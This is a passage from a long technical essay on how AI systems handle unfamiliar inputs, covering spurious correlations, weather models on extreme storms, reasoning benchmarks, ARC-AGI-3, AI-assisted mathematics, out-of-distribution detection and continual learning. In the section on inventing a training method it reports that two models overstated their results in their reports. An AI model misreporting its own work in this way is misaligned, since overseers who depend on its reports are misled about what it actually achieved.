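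In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, closed much of the gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. CLIP and a standard classifier both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and the classifier 32.6%. CLIP's training data may have included pictures like those in the tests. In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the pictures most similar to the test pictures from a web collection, and a model trained on the rest still did well overall. The following year they removed whole styles, and a model trained only on photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions. CLIP's robustness therefore depended a good deal on having most styles in its training data.

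Across many models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on unfamiliar ones tend to rise together. John Miller and colleagues documented this in 2021 and called it "accuracy on the line", because the models fall close to a straight line when their accuracies are plotted on a suitably stretched scale. Many researchers took it as evidence against models relying on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere, such as camels usually appearing in deserts. Relying on such a pattern would raise a model's accuracy on familiar images and lower it on unfamiliar ones, so the line would slope downward.

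Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that models with better in-distribution (ID) accuracy did worse on a large share of unfamiliar images. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each data set and recorded which unfamiliar examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searched those examples for a subset that showed this pattern. They checked each subset on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset was about −0.3 or lower.

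| Task | What changes | Unfamiliar examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | Group mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | Hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects (VLCS) | Photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | Hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
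| Wild animals | Camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects (PACS) | Sketches instead of other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 over 77% of it, so the remaining 23% must have produced the upward trend. A hospital that chose the classifier with the best average could end up with a poor one for a large group of its patients. In the animal pictures, the search picked out half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, and left out well-centred bobcats in daylight, which resemble the training data.

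Some evidence suggests that searching thousands of images for a negative correlation did not just turn up mislabelled ones, on which a better model would be marked wrong more often. Mislabelled images should be common among those that most models got wrong, but the correlation on those images was close to zero. The reversals also appeared, though more weakly, when the search used one family of architectures and the check used another. Choosing the images least similar to the training pictures did not find the reversed subsets, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain them.

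General vision-language models, tested without further training on these data sets, did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against calling this robustness. The data sets are public, so the models may already have trained on all the images. If they didn't, the "familiar" images are as new to them as the rest.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

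Weather provides a cleaner test of out-of-range values because storm strength is a number. AI weather models learn from about four decades of records, and on ordinary days they match or beat conventional physics simulations. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how such a model handles a storm stronger than any it has seen. They trained a version of FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015 with every Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone removed, then tested it on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

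This version forecast the world's weather about as well as one trained on all the data, but it predicted that Category 5 storms would reach only about Category 2. For a warning system, underestimating a storm is worse than overestimating it, and the model's overall accuracy did not reveal that it was underestimating these storms.

Other versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin. This surprised the researchers because the inputs indirectly reveal a storm's location, so the model could have learned separate patterns for each ocean. A strong Atlantic storm was a new combination of strength and location for a model trained without them, but the first model had no strong storms in its training data at all, so any such storm was outside its training range.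 Kang and colleagues found a similar difference between new combinations and out-of-range values in their video generators.

Sun and colleagues tested only one architecture, though they expect others that learn similarly to behave the same way. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result without removing any data. They compared leading AI weather models with the European weather centre's physics simulation on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The simulation was more accurate, and the AI models' errors were larger when an event broke the old record by a wider margin. An advantage of a physics simulation written by people is that its equations of motion still hold for an unprecedented storm.

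Climate researchers face a harder version of the problem because they want to use learned emulators, fast substitutes for full climate simulations, in conditions with no past analogue. Many emulators have already been trained on simulations of the future, so testing them on future scenarios reveals little about how they handle unfamiliar conditions. In 2026, researchers avoided this by training three networks only on the years 1850 to 2014, then testing them on 2015 to 2023 and on different emission pathways. The foundation model among them, ClimaX, had the lowest error overall but was more sensitive to the change in conditions, and errors in precipitation rose by up to 8.44% under extreme scenarios. That is a mild deterioration, but like the good result for Sun and colleagues' model, it is an average and could hide larger errors in particular cases.

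### Easy questions that strong models miss

Questions that are certainly unfamiliar to a language model are hard to find, so researchers often take an easy question and change its details. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) uses a puzzle of this form: "Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is three, Alice and her two sisters. Changing details such as the numbers of siblings leaves the structure and difficulty the same.

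Most of the models' scores nevertheless varied widely between variations, and many models were almost never right. The conventional language models gave confident explanations for their wrong answers. Control problems in a similar format ruled out difficulty reading the sentences or numbers as the cause. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem before they answer, did clearly better, but their scores still fluctuated. A system that had grasped the rule would do equally well however many brothers Alice has. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

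Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 recent models 544 easy questions in families of four related ones. They looked for questions where a failure would be surprising. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, these models got all four questions right in 85.8% of families.

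Random errors alone would produce most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will be right four times out of four in about 89% of cases. If the models could not handle some kind of question at all, their errors would be concentrated in certain families, and in some of these they would never succeed. The best five models succeeded at least once in every family, so their failures look like slips on material they can mostly handle rather than gaps in their vocabulary. Frequent slips can still make a system unsafe to rely on, and among the weaker models the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time reached 80.1 percentage points.

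The scores are also rising. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress over the previous six months.

About 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports that models are consistently weak on visual tasks people find easy, using 2,876 questions that range from reading text to tracking objects. Its designers didn't look at models' results when they checked that people could solve the tasks, which avoids the bias of choosing questions because models fail them.

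But the weakness does not extend to every visual task. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on where things are after something in a scene has moved. On whether one object is closer or further to the left than another, people were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near a given one, people scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. When the movement changed which object was in front, people were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer described the scene before the movement.

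### Games without instructions

The most ambitious test of novelty for frontier systems is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A player receives no rules and no goal, and has to discover both by acting. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

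with a maximum of 1. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs twice as many actions scores 25% on that level, so trying everything earns very little.

People solved every game, while the best frontier model scored 0.37%. In May, the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what went wrong. The models often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine such observations into a working model of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Pong and Breakout, and played by the wrong rules, which is the same error the household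 robot makes with the mirror.

By autumn the models had largely solved the test.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
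| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. The alternative uses the provider's own software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. The standard scores for the last two models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the higher ones from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not state the set-up for Fable 5.2. The gap is large, and a good part of the models' apparent difficulty with novelty was a failure to retain what they had just learned.

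ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It took notes on objects, positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. When researchers let it run code, it wrote small programs to model each game, including one that compared its predictions with what it observed. Astra's parameters stayed fixed throughout, but it built its world model of each game while playing.

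The games may not have been truly unfamiliar to Claude Opus 5, which appeared after the format became public, so its developers could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check using a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved much less on these games, and it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. This is consistent with training on games of the same general type, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company did. Such training can't fully explain the later scores, because the scored games are not public and each has its own rules to work out.

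How novel a game is depends on the model playing it. Another game's mechanics would be new kinds of thing for a program written for one of these games, but for a language model they are new combinations of familiar concepts, such as objects, rotation and keys. ARC Prize designed the games to require only basic knowledge that everybody shares, and concedes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, unlike those of the real world.

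Smaller systems have also improved on ARC-AGI-2, an older test with static puzzles. Faisal reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2026 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before, and that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Systems can evidently handle this sort of novelty by means other than size and broad training.

### Open problems in mathematics

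Mathematics provides the best evidence that trained systems can do more than rework familiar cases. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample takes very little time to check, and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

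A list of famous successes can mislead because it leaves out the failures. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder instead started from a list of open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

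Djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a system can sometimes do by searching widely. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so these figures don't support the suspicion.

Nobody knew the answers to these problems, so the models can't have copied them. Kang and colleagues' conclusion that a model imitates its nearest training case is false as a general claim about trained networks, though it may be right about small video generators.

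An open problem isn't necessarily an unanticipated input in the sense of the first section, meaning one the model doesn't adequately provide for. The unit distance problem involves only points, distances and counting, and a solution follows the same rules of proof as a school exercise. Everything a solution needs can be expressed in terms that were available beforehand. The problem is at most a new combination of them, though an extremely difficult one, and nothing in it corresponds to the mirror in the hallway.

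In mathematics, a system can also fail many times and still succeed, provided a mathematician or a proof-checking program can reject the bad attempts, whereas a car approaching a closed lane gets only one attempt. Reliable checking also helps in training, because a company can set a model new problems and score its answers automatically, which gives the model experience well beyond what people have written.

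Someone could object that hard proofs often require new concepts, which extend the vocabulary. Formally, a definition only abbreviates older terms, but mathematicians could not have found many of the great proofs without the right definitions. Choosing them is probably the closest that mathematics comes to discovering a new kind of thing. We can't tell from a count of solved problems how often the AI systems did this. That is worth finding out, because a system that regularly invents useful concepts in mathematics might be able to do so elsewhere.

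For now, the mathematical results mostly support the first section's moderate claim that a model fixed in advance can be good enough for a bounded domain. Mathematics with fixed axioms is about as well bounded as a domain can be, even though it has an unlimited supply of problems.

### Inventing a training method

A test by the research group Epoch AI shows how much the fixed rules may matter. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that Epoch asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems that would match a recent human method they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

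This contrasts with the Jacobian counterexample, which a Fable model helped to find that same summer. In both cases the vocabulary was familiar, since the models had presumably read thousands of papers on machine learning, and the result was checkable, since anybody can run a new training method and measure how well it works. But no set of axioms determines which training methods will work. Researchers have to test each one by experiment, which takes time and money and gives a somewhat noisy answer, so a model can't discard a thousand bad ideas as quickly or cheaply as it can discard a thousand bad proofs.

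This explanation is plausible but far from established. Epoch tested one task, while the mathematical successes come from many attempts at many problems. Even so, 68 of djbinder's top 100 are still open. Newer models might also have closed the gap. Epoch tried two of them, and they did better without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Once somebody publishes the answer to a test of invention, the next generation of models is likely to have been trained on it.

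## Recognising that an input is unfamiliar

A model fixed in advance might still be acceptable if the system could detect when the model does not apply. The household robot would not need a concept of reflection if its software detected that the hallway was unfamiliar and stopped the wheels. This proposal requires a detector that works on inputs nobody anticipated and a safe action for when it triggers.

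### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Researchers study detection under several names, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) try to distinguish in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In open-set recognition, a classifier trains on some of the categories in a data set, such as cats and dogs. It must then label new examples of those categories correctly and reject examples of the others, such as foxes. OOD detection is much the same task, but the unfamiliar inputs usually come from a different data set. Novelty detection has only one familiar category. In anomaly detection, the training data may already contain a few anomalies.

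Nearly every method computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the household robot sees 1,000 familiar scenes and 10 unfamiliar ones a day. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar scenes and 2 for unfamiliar ones.

| Threshold | False alarms per day | Unfamiliar scenes missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
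| 1 | 159 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 23 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 8.4 |

Because the curves overlap, no threshold makes both numbers small. Researchers often summarise a score by its AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The robot's score has an AUC of 0.92, but at the lowest threshold about 95% of its alarms are false. The AUC is high despite these false alarms because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

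### Confidence far from the data

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A network computes a number f_k for each label k and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of label k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

If the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class is low, the input might be unfamiliar. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for ReLU networks this probability approaches 1 as inputs move away from the origin in almost every direction, so an unfamiliar input can also receive a high probability.

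Such networks continue in straight lines beyond their data, so each f_k eventually changes at a constant rate with distance. Unless two of them change at exactly the same rate, the gap between the largest f_k and the others keeps growing. If there are two labels and the gap is 0.1 times the distance, the network's confidence is 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at 100.

A common way to calibrate classifiers is to divide every f_k by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the network in the example still reaches 99.995% confidence, but at a distance of 1,000. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, since the confidence is high. But the failure is specific to the architecture. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, which adds up bumps centred on the training examples, gives every label about the same probability far from the data,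 because all the bumps are close to zero there.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to cameras. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability when shown pictures of noise, including the nearby variants on which the network was most confident. This also lowered confidence on unrelated collections of pictures. But someone has to choose the unfamiliar examples, and a mirror in a hallway looks much more like the robot's training images than noise does.

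### House numbers that look too probable

A generative model seems better suited to recognising unfamiliar inputs because it assigns a probability to the input itself. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a low probability could identify novel inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this method can fail badly.

Nalisnick et al. (2019) trained Glow, a model that computes an image's exact probability density, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They scored each image by dividing −log₂ p(x) by the 3,072 numbers in the image, so a lower score means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389. Over a whole image, that difference makes the density of a typical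 house number about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image, even though the model was trained on CIFAR-10.

Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, as did models trained on pictures of clothes and tested on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. The model trained on the photographs never generates a house number.

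One explanation is that low-level statistics dominate the probability. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested this with a model that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. It can represent smoothness and edges but not a horse. On house numbers it scored 2.13 bits, the same as a full model. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the full model did better, with 3.12 bits against 3.25. The house numbers' high probability therefore comes from local features that most images share. A possible remedy is to divide the full model's probability by the local model's. The ratio gives photographs an advantage of 0.13 bits per number and house numbers none, and it detected unfamiliar images well in the paper's tests.

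A second explanation is that the most probable outcomes can differ from the typical ones. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But so many sequences have about 60 heads that nobody will ever see all heads. Images have thousands of dimensions, which makes the effect stronger. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away from it.

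Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test. For a batch of M inputs, it checks whether

| (1/M) × Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. The tolerance ε comes from repeatedly drawing batches from held-back familiar data and measuring how much they vary. The test raises an alarm when a batch is too probable as well as when it is too improbable, so it can catch the house numbers. It succeeded in several of the difficult cases, although results for the same pair of data sets varied drastically between types of model.

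The typicality test uses only an input's probability, so an unfamiliar input passes if that probability happens to be ordinary. A single image also gives the test much less information than a batch does, and a robot approaching a mirror has to act before it can collect a batch of images of other mirrors.

A third explanation is that the prior is at fault. The prior is the simple distribution of random numbers that a generative model transforms into images. It usually has a single hump, whereas real images form clusters, such as shoes and bags. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that stretching one hump over several clusters leaves areas of high probability outside them. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, a model with a one-hump prior gave points outside the clusters an average log-probability of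 −4.87, not far below the −3.25 it gave the real data. With a two-hump prior, the average for the outside points fell to −40.11. But the prior can't be the whole cause, because their one-hump model trained only on trousers, which form a single cluster, still gave handwritten digits too high a probability.

These explanations are mostly compatible, and a formula from the section on generative models helps to connect them. If unfamiliar inputs have the distribution u and the model is p, the average of −log p(x) over those inputs is

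H(u) + KL(u, p)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) point out in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that simple images have a low entropy H(u), which can outweigh a large divergence from the model. Even a perfect model of the training distribution can therefore give unfamiliar inputs a higher average probability than familiar ones. Dividing by a second model's probability removes the entropy term, which may be why ratios work better. However, a perfect model would give house numbers a probability of zero if they lay entirely outside the support of the photographs. Real models don't do this, which suggests, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede, that poor fit is also part of the problem.

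### When detection can be learned

All these methods learn from familiar data alone, which limits what they can achieve. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, without restrictions on the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, no algorithm is guaranteed to come close to the best possible detector in every case, however many familiar examples it is given.

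One obstacle is that the same input can sometimes be either familiar or unfamiliar. The best place for the boundary then depends on how the unfamiliar inputs are distributed, and the training data contain no information about that. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the work, proves that even when the two distributions are separate, detection with ordinary fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3,072 possible colour pictures of even a small size, so the guarantee has little practical value. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works universally.

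Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a weaker definition of learning that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the training data can look the same whether a gap contains familiar inputs or unfamiliar ones.

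They also found conditions that make detection possible. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept an input only if it lies within τ of some training example. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, engineers can work out in advance how many examples they need. Limits on how abruptly the probability density can change make detection learnable too.

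The value of τ depends on the unfamiliar inputs, so somebody has to know or assume it. A gap between house numbers and photographs of horses is plausible if the detector measures distance between suitable features, but a gap between open hallways and mirrored ones isn't. These theorems concern the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case.

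### A guarantee about false alarms

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong. The usual guarantee, called coverage, is that a set of possible answers will contain the right one with a chosen probability. Engineers can also use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold. They compute the scores of 99 familiar runs that the model did not train on and set the threshold at the 95th lowest. If the next run is also familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

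The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. An unfamiliar input breaks this condition by definition, so the guarantee covers false alarms but not missed unfamiliar inputs. Even the false-alarm rate can drift after deployment. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, list changes in the environment and in operators' habits, worn hardware, and sensor drift as reasons.

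One detector that has worked well so far uses a small world model trained on successful runs of a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. The model predicts a range for the next camera and joint readings, and the detector uses the width of that range as its score. With a threshold meant to allow at most 15% false alarms, it caught 95.1% of failures, mostly dropped cables, and passed 87.9% of successful runs. In one failed run, the score rose sharply before the cable fell.

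The evidence is thin because the test contained only nine failures and seven successes. The detector's 3.8-point lead over the next-best learned method on failures equals about a third of one run. The score also rose when the operator abandoned a grab without harm, since such grabs were uncommon in training. In a simulated task, a block in a new colour raised it as well. Ward and colleagues warn that harmless changes, such as a different background, could set off the alarm.

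### Predicting a world model's mistakes

Detectors can also check the videos a world model generates. Hansen and Wang, who trace such a model's hallucinations to gaps in its training data, developed three scores that require no labels or extra training:

- Turn the predicted code for the next frame into an image, encode that image again, and measure how much the code has changed.
- Measure how much the prediction shifts between the last steps of turning noise into a frame.
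- Generate the next frame several times from different noise and measure how much the results vary.

They divide each score by the amount of movement in the scene, because more movement raises all three. On 9,000 new sequences from the 200 training tasks, each score's correlation with the quality of the generated video was about 0.80 in absolute value. This strongly supports "predictable", but only for new sequences from familiar tasks. On the ten unseen tasks, the first score was 3.9, and it fell to about 1 after the model trained on recordings of those tasks. So it responds to unfamiliar environments, but this doesn't show that it can identify which predictions there are wrong.

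The evidence that hallucinations are "preventable" is weaker. Hansen and Wang used the first score to steer the agent towards situations where it predicted errors, and collected 50 recordings per unseen task. Further training on these raised the planning score from 0.276 to 0.325 out of 1, compared with 0.362 when experts or people collected the data. This is a useful gain from little data, but most of the failures remain. The method also requires changing the model, which a system with a fixed model can't do.

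### Distant questions with known answers

A detector based on distance relies on the assumption that the further an input is from the training data, the less reliable a system's predictions about it can be. Rocha and colleagues built a counterexample. The target was sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and test queries between 2.2 and 4 units away. A program that searches for formulas recovered the exact rule.

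The sine repeats every 2π, so some distant queries have the same answer as points inside the training range. These made up 56.3% of all queries. On average they were further from the training data than the other queries (1.16 against 0.82), and an ensemble of six neural networks disagreed about them more (0.78 against 0.57). Distance and disagreement therefore both tended to rank these queries as less familiar than the others, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.67. A system that abstained on distant inputs would tend to reject the answerable ones first.

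Abstaining was still the right choice for the neural networks, because they were badly wrong on both groups, with errors of 4.43 and 4.21. The distance score is misleading only for a system that has the rule. Such a system could also answer the other 43.7%, since the formula gives a value everywhere. Rocha and colleagues count those queries as open because they use only the rule's period and range to decide which answers the data determine. The training data cover just 61% of one period, so they can't show that the wave repeats. The repetition came from including the sine in the list of operations the program could use. Without the sine, the program returned a wrong formula, and the only warning was a poor fit to the training data.

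The experiment establishes that being far from the data is different from being unanswerable. The mirror is the reverse case, since it is close to the data but unanswerable.

Agreement between models is no safer a guide to whether an input is familiar. On the 1/r² target described earlier, Rocha and colleagues' ordinary ReLU networks all extrapolated in similar straight lines, so their disagreement at unfamiliar distances was only 9% as large as their error.

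### What to do after an alarm

Even a perfect detector only identifies an input as unfamiliar, so the system still needs a fallback action that is safe whatever the input turns out to be. Hein and colleagues mention switching to other sensors and asking a doctor to check a diagnosis. Both work only if the backup can respond in time and doesn't fail on the same inputs as the model. If the model mistakes a reflection in a mirror for a hallway, a second camera would capture the same reflection, but a sonar sensor would detect the glass.

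The cost of the fallback also determines where the threshold should be. If p is the probability that the input is unfamiliar, M the cost of carrying on when it is, and F the cost of a needless fallback, the system should fall back when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Stopping delays a robot in a hallway by a few seconds. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as that delay, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. An X-ray reading service can likewise refer doubtful scans to a doctor, as long as false alarms don't take up all the doctor's time. But in both cases, the probability of a harmful mistake depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the training data don't show.

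Stopping is a safe fallback for a slow robot on a level floor, but not for a car in the fast lane, an aircraft in flight or a surgical robot halfway through an incision. These systems need the kind of backup controller that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, and the backup needs its own model that still holds in the unfamiliar situation. Timing also matters. A household robot can safely refuse a 30-kilogram box while the box is on the floor, but once it is carrying the box down the hallway, stopping safely depends on a stopping distance it cannot predict.

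A safe fallback also leaves the task unfinished. If the robot detects the mirror and stops, it will stop in the same place the next day, and the boxes will stay at the front door until somebody, or the robot itself, revises the model.

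## Learning after deployment

The household robot that stops at the mirror every day needs a new model. Its engineers can write one and install it, or the robot can learn one while it works. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that agents in the real world have to keep learning because the world is too big for any finished model, a view they call the big world hypothesis.

### Is the world too big?

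Javed presented an early version in a talk in March 2023. According to a summary by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Javed claimed that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to act even with unlimited data. This limit would come from the agent's capacity, so filling gaps in the training data wouldn't remove it.

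In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton gave the argument in four steps:

1. The world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents.
2. An agent's model of the world is therefore a severe approximation.
3. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.
4. So the agent has to keep learning as it moves around.

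The opposing view is that many problems have simple solutions, which a large enough model can represent without needing later updates. For example, Newton's law of gravity fits on one line and applies to every planet.

The first step is hard to dispute, but a task may depend on very little of the world. The car-painting robot in Poole and Mackworth's textbook can ignore nearly everything outside its booth. Only the complexity of the relevant part matters, and that varies from task to task.

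The second step is an empirical claim, with some evidence for it. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, propose that in a big world the smallest achievable error should fall as 1/cᵏ, where c is the agent's capacity and k is a constant, so that extra capacity always brings a substantial improvement. They took the idea from language models, whose error follows a similar curve, so text, at least, looks like a big world. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated an exponent of about 0.34 for the part of the error that depends on model size, which means that ten times as many parameters cut that part roughly in half.

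Simple rules don't guarantee a simple solution. The rules of Go fit on a page, and programs play it better than any human. Yet in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, in more than 97% of games by steering it into positions it misjudged. KataGo's model of Go was incomplete, though "severe approximation" is a poor description of a program that beats champions.

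For the third step, suppose the household robot stops in 30 centimetres on tiles and 10 centimetres on a rug, but its model has room for only one stopping distance. If it spends equal time on each, the best fixed number is 20, which is wrong by 10 centimetres every time. A robot that always uses its latest measurement is wrong only on the first stop after it changes floors, so it benefits from continual learning even though nothing in the house changes. But an engineer could add a variable for floor type, and then a fixed model with two stopping distances would do better than either. The third step therefore holds only where the second does, when the agent lacks the capacity for the extra variables.

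The fourth step doesn't always follow. Kumar and colleagues concede that a limited agent may keep meeting new information and still do best by settling on a fixed policy. If every past observation is equally informative about the future, the agent gains nothing by replacing an old one with a new one. They say real environments aren't like this. That seems right for homes and roads, but their proof doesn't establish it.

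What counts as learning is also unsettled. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games by keeping notes while its weights stayed fixed. Sutton objects that a language model's weights never change in use. Javed accepts that context changes what a model does, but doesn't think that is enough. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Some learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet, and it is hard to imagine doing that from notes.

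### An agent inside the Game of Life

Kumar and colleagues assume a limit on the agent's capacity. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (December 2025), Alex Lewandowski and colleagues derive such a limit from the fact that an agent is part of its environment.

One example of an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares. The next colour of each square depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. This rule is enough to run any computer program, so a large enough patch of squares can run a learning agent. The agent is an automaton that, at each step, receives an input x, produces an output π(x, θ), and changes its internal state from θ to u(x, θ). The internal state serves as a network's parameters, and u is the agent's learning method.

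A patch of n squares has at most 2ⁿ internal states, so there are always some sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent can't produce. Adding squares raises the limit but never removes it, because the patch is still a finite part of an infinite grid. The first of Sutton's four steps is therefore true of every agent of this kind, but this doesn't show whether the limit matters for carrying boxes.

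To get from limited capacity to continual learning, the paper introduces a goal called interactivity. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. An agent's interactivity is

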